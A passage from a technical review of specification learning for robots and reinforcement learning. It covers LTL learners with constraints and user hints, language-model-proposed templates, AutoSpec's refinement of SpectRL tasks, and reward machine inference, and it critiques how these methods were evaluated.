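They compared it with an existing learner and a modified version of that learner on ten tests, nine of which allowed only one error per trace. None of the three methods recovered the correct formula in any test. For a rule that the air conditioning must come on one step after a room is both hot and occupied, the new method usually returned G(AC → Occ), meaning that the air conditioning is on only when someone is there. This reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. When the target was G ¬x₀, the existing learner returned its opposite, G x₀, and the new method returned ¬x₀, which restricts only the first step.

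Fahim and colleagues argue that their formulas are closer to the targets than the older learner's. This is true in most of the tests, but they judge closeness by eye and leave a numerical measure to future work. They also give no results for the same traces without errors, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the corrupted data and how much from the preference for small formulas.

*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses labelled demonstrations to teach the robot individual behaviours, such as turning on a light, rather than to infer a temporal formula. The user supplies the formula when the robot is already in use. Ten behaviours can form 100,000 five-step sequences, and this approach avoids having to demonstrate each one. It also removes the risk of inferring the wrong formula from a few examples, but someone has to write the formula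 correctly.

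## Constraints and hints supplied by the user

People who can't write a whole formula may still know something about it, such as which events it mentions or what kind of rule it is. A learner can use this knowledge to restrict the search for one task, instead of applying the same fragment or catalogue to every task. Neider and Roy describe earlier tools in which the user supplies a formula with question marks in place of some propositions or larger missing parts. Newer systems also accept general rules about a formula's structure, or answers to questions in ordinary English.

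### Constraints on a formula's syntax

*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2024) presents ATLAS, a tool that learns an LTL formula from accepted and rejected traces and from constraints on the formula's syntax tree. The user writes the constraints in first-order logic, as statements about nodes and their children. For example, to require a safety invariant, which is a formula G φ where φ has no temporal operators, the user states that the root is a G and that no node below it is a G, F, U or X. The user can also set objectives, such as using certain propositions as often as possible, and give each a priority.

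ATLAS turns all this into a single problem for a solver:

1. It sets up a limited number of nodes. The solver must choose an operator or proposition for each node and link it to its children.
2. For each trace, node and step, a true-or-false variable records whether the node's subformula holds there. Rules connect these variables. For instance, an F node holds at a step exactly when its child holds at that step or a later one. The traces are infinite, but each ends in a repeating loop, so a finite number of steps is enough.
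3. The root must hold at the first step of every accepted trace and fail at the first step of every rejected one.
4. The user's constraints become further requirements. The objectives become clauses that the solver may break at a cost, and it looks for the solution with the lowest total cost.

The constraints are therefore hard restrictions and the objectives are soft preferences. A small formula is one of the default objectives.

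Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. The developer accepts the trace "A; B; B; …" and rejects "B; R; R; …", in which the robot enters R and never leaves. A learner might return A ∧ X G B, which means the robot starts in A and then stays in B forever, but the developer only wanted to stop the robot from getting stuck in R.

The smallest fitting formula is even less useful, since A alone fits both traces. Working through the example by hand shows what each further piece of information adds:

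| Information supplied | A smallest fitting formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| the two traces | A | the robot starts in A |
| the formula must mention R | A ∨ R | the robot starts in A or R |
| it must also have the form G φ | G ¬R | the robot never enters R |
| the developer also accepts "A; R; B; B; …" | G F ¬R | the robot never gets stuck in R |

The constraints and the traces are both necessary. With all three traces but no constraints, the answer would still be A. With both constraints but only the first two traces, it would be G ¬R, which bans the robot from R altogether.

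If the developer had instead asked for a safety invariant, which sounds reasonable for a rule about a dangerous region, the first two traces would again give G ¬R, with no sign of a problem. After the third trace, no safety invariant would fit, because the rejected trace visits only regions that the accepted traces also visit. The developer could then see that the constraint was wrong, but only because they had thought to record a brief visit to R.

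### What the ATLAS experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues compared ATLAS with two other learners on 138 problems with constraints, giving each tool three minutes per problem. Neider and Gavran's learner takes no constraints, so it had to list fitting formulas until it reached an expected one. LTLSketcher fills in partial formulas, and Zhang and colleagues gave it the closest template it could express.

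| Task | Problems | ATLAS | Neider and Gavran's learner | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a two-process algorithm | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Describing a voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Repairing a robot's specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weakening an invariant | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

ATLAS solved 113 of the problems, while the other tools solved 35 and 13. However, a problem counted as solved only if the tool returned a formula from a list the researchers had prepared, and only ATLAS could use all the information that pointed to those formulas. The results show that ATLAS can use correct constraints, but not how much a constraint reduces the number of traces needed or what happens when a constraint is wrong.

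Some of the constraints contain much of the answer. In the two-process algorithm, each process has a critical section, cs₀ or cs₁, that it must not enter while the other process is in its own. Zhang and colleagues asked for a safety invariant that used cs₀ and cs₁ as much as possible, and ATLAS found G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁). The learner only had to find how to combine the two propositions. Still, more traces might not have helped an unconstrained learner, because it could return a formula meaning that the first process starts outside its critical section, which is true of every run.

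The repair task applies the user's knowledge less strictly. A robot arm's specification, F green ∧ G ¬red, requires it to reach a green region and avoid a red one, but in new demonstrations the arm also visits a blue region. The user sets an objective to keep as much of the old formula as possible, and ATLAS adds F blue. If the old formula were wrong, enough traces could outweigh this objective.

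### When a constraint slows the search

A smaller hypothesis space isn't always faster to search. Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, 2026) tested ATLAS with and without a constraint based on GR(1), the fragment that the Spectra robot tool accepts. A GR(1) formula states that if a system's surroundings meet certain assumptions, the system meets certain guarantees. On 60 GR(1) targets, ATLAS found a fitting formula for 33 without the constraint and 22 with it. On 60 targets in other forms, the constraint reduced the number from 18 to 1.

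Kouteili and colleagues explain that ATLAS still encodes all of LTL and then uses the constraint as a filter, which adds to the solver's work. Their tool, GR1MINE, fixes the temporal operators in advance and searches only for the Boolean formulas that go between them. It found a fitting formula for all 60 GR(1) targets and 38 of the others.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the ATLAS constraint allowed only one simple kind of GR(1) formula, and some targets may not have had a fitting formula of that kind. But the constraint did slow the search. In two groups of tasks that both versions of ATLAS often solved, the constrained version took 60 to 68 seconds on average, and the unconstrained version took 17 to 29.

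The constraint also helped ensure that the specifications could be implemented, which mattered because Kouteili and colleagues wanted a program to build working controllers from them. Of the 51 formulas that unconstrained ATLAS returned, 12 were impossible to implement. One required the controller to make another device send a request. All the GR(1) formulas from both tools could be implemented, because the form separates what the surroundings do from what the system must do.

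For the other 22 targets not written in GR(1) form, GR1MINE returned nothing before its three-minute limit. Kouteili and colleagues report that these were exactly the targets containing patterns that GR(1) doesn't allow. A user would see only a timeout, because GR1MINE keeps trying more complicated Boolean formulas and never establishes that no GR(1) formula fits. For the 38 targets where it did return a formula, Kouteili and colleagues don't report how many formulas matched the target.

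### Labels for traces that separate two formulas

ATLAS is mainly for experts who can write logical constraints. Roy and Huang designed their learner for people who can't, but who can tell whether a behaviour is acceptable. It builds every LTLf formula up to a chosen size and temporal depth, keeps those that fit the labels so far, and then chooses which traces the user should label next:

1. The user labels a few initial traces, and the learner takes a smallest fitting formula as its hypothesis.
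2. It picks another formula from the version space, called a rival, and looks for a trace on which the two disagree.
3. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking the user anything.
4. Otherwise the user labels the trace. The label must contradict one of the two formulas. If it contradicts the hypothesis, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.
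5. The learner removes every other formula that the label contradicts and returns to step 2, until no rivals remain.

To find a trace on which two formulas disagree, the learner first checks a pool of up to 5,000 short traces. If none of them works, it builds a trace one step at a time, working out what each formula requires of the remaining steps. For example, after a step where neither a nor b is true ("wait"), a U b can no longer become true, but F b still can. Adding a step with b gives "wait; b", the shortest trace that distinguishes the two.

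Roy and Huang prove that this procedure finds the target, or an equivalent formula, after at most N − 1 labels beyond the initial ones, where N is the number of inequivalent formulas in the hypothesis space. Each label rules out either the hypothesis or the rival, along with all formulas equivalent to the one ruled out. Correct labels never rule out the target, so after N − 1 labels only the target and its equivalents can remain. The theorem requires that the hypothesis space contain the target and that the learner compare the hypothesis with every rival and find a distinguishing trace whenever one exists.

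This bound is very loose. For 90 inequivalent Response constraints it allows 89 labels, whereas perfect halving would need seven. In the experiments, the learner needed far fewer labels than the bound allows. On average, for targets of size seven, it generated 3.9 million formulas, but the user labelled only 20.9 traces, including the first ten. Most labels eliminated many formulas, even though the learner didn't optimize for this. A version that chose rivals to split the version space evenly saved only about half a label on average across all the free targets.

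### Thirty-six targets and a simulated teacher

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 targets. For 20 of them, which they call free targets, any sequence of events could occur. The other 16 came from four simulated environments: an office, a taxi and two small mazes with a key and a locked door. For these 16, the learner could ask only about traces that were possible in the environment. A program that knew the target simulated the user, and the learner ran five times on each target with different random choices.

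The learner found the target in all 100 free runs, using 16.2 labels on average, and in all 80 environment runs, using 12.5. The theorem predicts this success because the experiment met its conditions. In particular, Roy and Huang set the size limit one node above the target's size. A real user wouldn't know that size, and a limit set too high makes the search slow. For targets of size seven, raising the limit from eight to nine increased the running time from about 9 seconds to 70 and the memory from 0.7 to 3.5 gigabytes.

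Success in an environment is also a weaker standard, because formulas that differ only on impossible traces count as equivalent. In the taxi simulation, F g means that the passenger reaches the destination, and F(p ∧ F g) means that the taxi picks the passenger up and then delivers them. The two agree on every possible trace because a delivery requires a pickup. If someone reused the specification where passengers could arrive some other way, the two formulas would no longer be equivalent.

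A quicker version of the learner compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time and stopped if none of them led to a question. It found the target in 92 of the 100 free runs but in 40 of the 80 environment runs. The three rivals were often other ways of writing the same hypothesis. Full comparison took an average of 0.7 more labels for free targets and 3.8 more in the environments.

### Ranking and pruning

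The user can also give hints. Roy and Huang's learner offers five kinds of question: whether something happens that shouldn't, whether something required is missing, whether events are in the wrong order, whether a task is unfinished, and whether something happens too often or not often enough. Each kind corresponds to a family of patterns. The question about missing behaviour, for example, covers F B, G(B → F B′) and G(B → X F B′), where B and B′ are Boolean formulas. After a "yes", the user may also describe the requirement in words, which a person or a tool must then translate into LTLf.

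The learner can use the answer in two ways. **Ranking** compares the hypothesis first with the rivals closest to the hinted family but keeps all the others. **Pruning** searches only the hinted family at first. Only if no formula there fits the labels does the search widen, first to formulas with the same outermost operator as some formula in the family, and then to the whole hypothesis space.

The table gives the results for hints about the kind of problem, with full comparison of rivals:

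| Hint | Free runs that found the target | Labels | Environment runs that found the target | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 of 100 | 16.2 | 80 of 80 | 12.5 |
| correct, ranking | 100 of 100 | 16.0 | 80 of 80 | 12.4 |
| correct, pruning | 100 of 100 | 14.6 | 80 of 80 | 10.5 |
| incorrect, ranking | 100 of 100 | 15.7 | 80 of 80 | 12.6 |
| incorrect, pruning | 74 of 100 | 13.7 | 43 of 80 | 8.8 |

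Correct pruning saved an average of 1.6 labels per target for free targets and 2.0 in the environments. These averages understate its effect on targets that belonged to one of the five families. Only 10 of the 20 free targets did, and pruning saved an average of about 3.2 labels on those. For the other ten, the simulated teacher answered "unsure" and the learner ran as usual. In the environments, 14 of the 16 targets belonged to a family.

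Incorrect pruning used even fewer labels than correct pruning because many runs quickly settled on the wrong formula. A user who saw the questions stop early might think the run had succeeded.

Whether pruning is worthwhile depends on how often hints are wrong. If one hint in ten were wrong, and these failure rates held, pruning would lead to the wrong formula in about 2.6% of free runs and 4.6% of environment runs. That seems a large risk to take to save one or two labels, at least where a mistake could be dangerous. Ranking avoids this risk, but with full comparison it saved almost nothing. It was more useful in the quicker version, where correct ranking hints raised the number of successful environment runs from 40 to 64.

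Roy and Huang also tested hints that state a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". On the free targets where the teacher could give such a hint, correct hints reduced the average number of labels from 16.0 to 14.1. In the delivery robot example, which started from only two labelled traces, this hint reduced the total from 20 labels to 16. Incorrect hints of this type, again with pruning, lowered success to 58 of 100 free runs.

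### Why a wrong hint can go unnoticed

The learner widens its search when no formula in the restricted space fits, but this doesn't always correct bad pruning. In one of Roy and Huang's failures, the target was G F a, the incorrect hint was F a, and the learner returned F G a.

The target and the returned formula differ only on the empty trace, which has no steps. On that trace, G F a is true because there is no step to check, while F G a and the hint F a are false because each requires at least one step.

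The pruned search keeps only formulas that reject every short trace the hint rejects. This removes G F a, which accepts the empty trace, and keeps F G a. Only a label for the empty trace would reveal the mistake, but the learner never receives one. It requests labels only for traces on which two remaining formulas disagree, and all the remaining formulas reject the empty trace. The ten initial traces don't include it either, as each has between one and six steps. F G a fits every label the learner receives, so the search never widens.

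The mistake is harmless here because nobody needs a rule for a robot that runs for zero steps. Roy and Huang deliberately chose incorrect requirements that were as close to correct as possible, so some of the other failures may be equally minor. But the same thing can happen with traces that matter. When a hint wrongly excludes some behaviour, the remaining formulas may all classify it the same way, in which case the learner won't query it.

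A truthful answer can cause the same problem. Suppose the delivery robot's owner sees a pickup without a delivery and says that something required is missing. The owner's rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), is not in the family for missing behaviour because it contains U. After the owner accepts "pickup; deliver", every formula in the family that still fits also accepts "pickup; pickup; deliver". Since these formulas all agree on that trace, the learner won't choose it. Another trace might still expose the error, such as one in the initial sample that includes a double pickup.

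The simulated teacher avoided this by answering "unsure" whenever the target was outside every family. A person wouldn't know which formulas each family contains. For example, the target F a ∧ G ¬b requires a and forbids b. A user could truthfully say both that something required is missing and that something forbidden happens, but neither family contains a rule that combines the two. Even careful users may therefore often give incorrect pruning hints. Roy and Huang haven't yet tested the learner with people, and they list this and mistaken labels as future work.

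### Templates proposed by language models

Language models can also suggest what a formula should look like. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) give ChatGPT some accepted traces and an English description and ask for five formulas. Their tool, Janaka, scores each formula by how well it fits the traces. If none scores well enough, Janaka replaces randomly chosen parts of the best ones with blanks, and a solver fills the blanks to maximize the score.

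The researchers tested this on 17 formulas. They judged for themselves that the final result expressed the intended meaning in 16 cases and that Janaka had improved on the language model's formula in 12. Without a description, the model rarely produced anything useful. Without the model, Janaka started from an empty template and found no useful formula before its time limit.

They don't show that the final formulas were right. The paper prints ten repaired formulas, for five of the targets under two scoring methods, and none is equivalent to its target. One target says that after logging in, a user stays logged in until they log out or the session expires:

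G(p → X(q U (r ∨ s)))

Here p is logging in, q is staying logged in, r is the session expiring and s is logging out. The language model began its formula with F instead of G, which made it almost meaningless, since any step without a login satisfies it. Janaka corrected this but also changed the X:

G(p → G(q U (r ∨ s)))

This version rejects the simplest legal session, in which the user logs in at the first step, stays logged in at the second and logs out at the third, because it requires q, r or s to be true at the first step. Gupta and colleagues still gave it 4.25 out of 5 when they graded it by hand. The model's suggestion had the right form apart from one operator, so a template with blanks for the two changed operators would still allow the target formula. The error probably came from relying on the score and a few accepted traces to choose between the formulas that matched the template.

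Gupta and colleagues don't report how often their templates contained the target. The other evidence comes from program synthesis, where that rate varies greatly by subject. *Guided Tensor Lifting* describes a system that translates C code into a compact notation for array operations, using a grammar of templates built from a model's guesses. Array references that no guess used keep a small default weight. But in the paper's example, operators that no guess used get a probability of zero, so the search can never try them.

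Despite this hard restriction, the system translated 99% of its test programs correctly, so the guesses must have included the necessary operators nearly every time. This case is unusually favourable because the language model can see the original program and a verifier checks the answer against it. If the grammar excluded the right translation, the system would normally return no answer rather than a wrong one.

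Language models' proposals are much less reliable in less favourable subjects. In *Narcissus*, Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith (2026) counted the tasks for which at least one of a model's proposed programs was already a solution, meaning that it produced the right outputs for the given examples. The share was 20% to 31% for text editing, depending on the model, but only 1% for manipulating bit strings.

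They then compared ways of using the proposals to guide a search. On the 587 bit-manipulation tasks, an unguided search solved 302. A search that weighted the grammar rules by their use in the proposals, as HYSYNTH does, solved 102, or 57 with a different search method. This weighting worked like a hard restriction in practice, though in principle it is a soft preference. Rules that the proposals never used got such low weight that the search ran out of time before trying them.

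The paper's own system, Narcissus, gives every rule a minimum score and also takes into account where in a program the proposals used that rule. It solved 350 of the tasks. On a set of 100 visual puzzles, it solved 40, while the proposals alone solved only 13. Most of the proposals were wrong as whole programs but contained parts that the search could reuse.

How a learner uses a language model's suggestions matters even more when it relies on labelled traces, because no verifier checks the result. Roy and Huang propose using a language model to translate a user's answers into LTLf, but they haven't tested this. If the translations are often slightly wrong, as Gupta and colleagues' examples suggest, it would be safer to use them for ranking candidates than for pruning them.

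## Refining reinforcement learning tasks within the SpectRL language

The learners discussed so far had to infer an unknown specification. AutoSpec, a system from late 2025, starts with a specification the user has written and tightens it when a robot can't learn to satisfy it.

The robot learns by reinforcement learning. A program called an agent tries actions in an environment, usually a simulated one, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. Rewards are hard to design for a task with several stages, so the user can instead write the task as a logical specification, which software converts into rewards. The agent then looks for a policy that maximizes the probability that its runs satisfy the specification. Each run is a trace of environment states, such as the robot's position and remaining fuel.

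### Four constructs and a graph

*A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) introduced SpectRL, which has four constructs. In the table, b is a condition on a single state.

| Construct | A run satisfies it if |
|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true in some state |
| φ ensuring b | the run satisfies φ and b is true in every state |
| φ₁; φ₂ | the first part of the run satisfies φ₁ and the rest satisfies φ₂ |
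| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one of the two |

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, give the example of an agent in a building with nine rooms. It starts in one corner, S₀, and must go to either of two neighbouring corners, S₁ or S₂, and then to the far corner, S₃, without touching an obstacle O:

((achieve S₁ or achieve S₂); achieve S₃) ensuring avoid O

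This task becomes a graph with four edges: S₀→S₁, S₀→S₂, S₁→S₃ and S₂→S₃. Each edge is a smaller task of getting from one region to the next while avoiding O. The DiRL algorithm trains a separate policy for each edge it explores and looks for the path with the highest overall chance of success. The graph comes from the formula alone, so it can include edges that the building makes impossible. In this example, no direct route leads from S₂ to S₃, and DiRL can only learn this by trying to train a policy for that edge.

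The language was restricted to make training easier, not to help a learner identify the user's task. Because the language has only these constructs, software can automatically give the agent partial credit for finishing some of the stages.

### What SpectRL cannot express

SpectRL can't require a robot to patrol two rooms forever. An endless run satisfies a SpectRL task only if some finite beginning of it does. So if an endless patrol satisfied a task, it would do so after finitely many steps, and a robot that stopped moving at that point would satisfy the task too. A user can only require a fixed number of rounds, such as "achieve A; achieve B; achieve A; achieve B". Similarly, SpectRL can require a robot to avoid a region until it finishes its task, but not forever.

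*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) gives a proof that SpectRL can express any finitary specification, by writing out the accepted sequences step by step. This can be true only if all runs have the same length or the state includes a clock. If a run satisfies a SpectRL formula, repeating one of its steps gives another run that satisfies it, because none of the four constructs limits how long anything takes. A formula that accepts "pickup; deliver" must therefore also accept "pickup; pickup; deliver", which the delivery robot's owner wants to reject. The owner could exclude the second sequence only by adding information to the state, such as whether the robot is already carrying something.

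### How AutoSpec refines a task

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, designed AutoSpec for tasks that are correct but too coarse to guide the agent. It works on the graph, one edge at a time:

1. A base algorithm such as DiRL learns policies for the edges.
2. If the policy for an edge succeeds less often than a chosen threshold p, AutoSpec samples some of its runs.
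3. AutoSpec uses these runs to refine the edge, and the agent trains on the result. There are four kinds of refinement, which AutoSpec tries in a fixed order.
4. AutoSpec keeps the first refinement that raises the success rate above p, has the base algorithm learn new policies for the changed graph, and goes on to the next edge.

The four refinements, in order, are:

- **SeqRefine** shrinks the target region to the part that sampled runs reached (ReachRefine) and removes places where runs failed from the safe region (AvoidRefine).
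- **AddRefine** adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, which splits the edge into two shorter ones.
- **PastRefine** draws a straight boundary between starting points that led to success and those that led to failure, and keeps the successful side.
- **OrRefine** sends the agent through another region in the graph that already has an edge to the target.

The first two refinements use convex hulls. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points.

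In one nine-room example, the agent must reach a region called MID and then a goal. Part of MID is a trap that the agent can't leave. Entering the trap completes the first edge, so the agent has no reason to avoid it, but it then can't complete the second. AutoSpec compares runs that started from different parts of MID and redraws the region without the trap.

### Results in rooms and with a robot arm

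Ambadkar and colleagues tested the refinements separately in nine-room environments, with DiRL as the base algorithm:

| Problem | Refinement | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| the goal region includes a blocked room | ReachRefine | 15% | 85% |
| the shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | AvoidRefine | 30% | 75% |
| the route is long | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| the goal is unreachable from some starting points | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

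In a fifth test, OrRefine found a way round a blocked path on which the agent had never succeeded.

Some of these gains may come from an easier test. The simulator picks starting points and goals at random from the task's regions. If it picked them from the redrawn regions when measuring success after refinement, the test no longer included goals in the blocked room or starting points with no way out.

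In a larger environment with 100 rooms and a task with several alternative routes, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from nearly 0% to about 60%. It could not help LSTS, another base algorithm, which spreads its training over all the edges at once, because LSTS never succeeded on three parts of the task and AutoSpec had no successful runs to learn from. With randomised walls and regions, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, or 50% according to the appendix. These figures come from only five random layouts. AutoSpec took about 390 seconds, compared with 240 for DiRL alone.

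The last test used PandaGym, a simulated robot arm that had to reach two regions in turn, around a wall it couldn't sense. AutoSpec shrank the first region and then restricted where the arm could start its move to the second. Ambadkar and colleagues report that both changes helped, but give the success rates only in plots. They present this as a high-dimensional test, although the state consists of only six numbers, the coordinates of the gripper and the goal.

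The researchers set the threshold p at 99% so that AutoSpec would keep refining and the gains would be easy to see. But no success rate in the table reaches 99%, and the appendix describes refined edges that succeeded only 50–70% of the time. AutoSpec should have rejected those refinements under the published rule, so the experiments seem to have used a looser rule that the paper doesn't describe.

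### Regions that a hull cannot describe

AutoSpec restricts its search in two ways. The refined task must still be a SpectRL graph, and any region AutoSpec redraws must have a simple shape, usually one based on a convex hull. The shape restriction can cause errors even when SpectRL could express the right task.

Suppose the target region is a strip of floor ten metres long, with a locked cupboard between the 4-metre and 6-metre marks. The robot can enter the strip on either side of the cupboard. If the sampled runs reached only points between 2 and 3 metres, ReachRefine keeps just that one metre. It correctly removes the cupboard from the target region, along with seven of the eight usable metres.

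If another run then reaches the 8-metre mark, the hull stretches from 2 to 8 metres and includes the cupboard again. More samples can't fix this, because no single hull can include floor on both sides of the cupboard without including the cupboard. PastRefine's straight boundary has the same problem with a trap in the middle of a region. Small samples are also riskier when the state has more dimensions. For example, in six dimensions, a hull around six or fewer points has no volume.

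AvoidRefine can close a gap that the agent needs, because it fits one hull around the last few states of all the failed runs. If some runs hit the left side of a doorway and others hit the right, the hull covers the doorway. If there is no other way through, the agent fails in training and AutoSpec rejects the refinement. But if there is a longer route, the agent may learn to use it, and the doorway stays forbidden. In the narrow-passage test, closing the short route was useful because the agent often failed there. With only a few failed runs, AutoSpec could close a good route in the same way.

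### What the guarantee covers

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined task also satisfies the original. ReachRefine and PastRefine only shrink regions that the agent must reach, and AvoidRefine only shrinks the region where the agent may go. AddRefine adds a stop on the way to the same target, and OrRefine's detour must obey the original edge's safety condition. The proof doesn't depend on how well a hull fits, because a bad fit can only remove allowed behaviour.

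This prevents AutoSpec from making a task easier by loosening it. If the user says to avoid an obstacle, no refinement will let the robot drive through it. The restriction also means that even the best policy can't satisfy the refined task more often than the original. Refinement helps only because the agent had failed to find a good policy for the original task.

The same guarantee prevents AutoSpec from repairing a task that is too strict. Suppose the user draws the forbidden region too large, so that it covers a doorway the robot was meant to use. Every refinement will forbid the doorway too. If the doorway was the only way through, the success rate stays at zero and the user can see that something is wrong. If there is another route, the robot learns to take it and the mistake stays hidden. AutoSpec's own errors also persist, because each refinement can only narrow the one before it.

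AutoSpec can't detect when a task is looser than its user intended, because it learns from the agent's exploration and nobody labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable. If the user forgot to forbid a wet floor and the robot crosses it safely, AutoSpec counts that run as a success and may put a waypoint there. The experiments therefore measure whether refinement makes a task easier to learn, not whether it helps identify what a person wants.

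### Limiting the number of states instead

Another line of work learns reward machines, which limit memory instead of grammar. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state when certain events happen and gives rewards when it does. Unlike a SpectRL graph, it can contain loops, so two states are enough to reward a robot for patrolling between rooms A and B. The machine stays in the first state until the robot reaches room A, and in the second until the robot reaches room B. The machine then gives a reward and returns to the first state. Two states can also track whether a switch has been pressed an even number of times, which LTLf cannot express.

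*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that limiting the number of states leaves only finitely many machines that differ in behaviour. That number still grows quickly as the limit rises. With four possible events, there are 531,441 ways to connect three states and about 4.3 billion ways to connect four, before choosing any rewards.

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2021) tests limits of five and ten states on tasks where the agent sees only the room it is in. In the cookie task, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms. Four states are enough to remember everything useful: there is no cookie, there is one in an unknown room, it is in the first room, or it is in the second. In the symbol task, the agent reads one of nine possible instructions and must follow it in another room. Remembering the instruction takes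 nine states, plus one for before the agent reads it.

The learner looks for the machine that best predicts which observations can come next. The table shows the lowest average cost that any of four search methods found on the training data, where a lower cost means a better fit:

| Task | Steps of experience | Limit of 5 states | Limit of 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 1,000 | 12.6 | 6.5 |
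| Cookie | 1,000,000 | 26,462.6 | 26,461.7 |
| Symbol | 1,000,000 | 29,687.7 | 27,050.4 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues used these figures to compare search methods, but the figures also suggest how the limit on states affects the result. With little data, the extra states almost halved the cost on the cookie task, although four states are enough for it. The extra states were probably fitting chance patterns in the sample, because the advantage disappeared with a million steps. In the symbol task, the cost was still about 10% higher with the smaller limit after a million steps, which suggests that five states are too few. The learner's output would not reveal this, since it is always the best machine within the limit.

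Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, come closer to testing identification by trying to recover the reward machine behind an agent's behaviour without seeing its rewards. For a patrol of four rooms, they found six machines that fitted, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. They prove that a machine explaining the agent's whole policy can always be found from histories as long as the number of places in the environment times the square of the limit on the machine's states. For this patrol, that length is 256 steps, but six were enough in practice.

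The result was less reassuring for a block-stacking task, in which the robot had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. With a limit of four states, the size of the true machine, more than 1,000 machines fitted the robot's behaviour. With a limit of three, only one fitted, not counting copies with renamed states, and it was not the true one. It probably merged success with failure, because the robot moves at random after either outcome and so gives the learner no reason to distinguish them.

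Newer methods need less information from the user but keep the limit on states. The method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also learns which places in the environment count as the same event, and can request longer histories when needed. Prob-IRM, the learner in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), allows for sensors that misreport events. It combines a hard limit on states with a soft preference for short machines, and may leave some examples unexplained if that makes the machine simpler. Agents using it performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines. But it might drop a rare, genuine behaviour that looks like sensor noise. To reduce that risk, it generates extra examples from the machine it has already learned.
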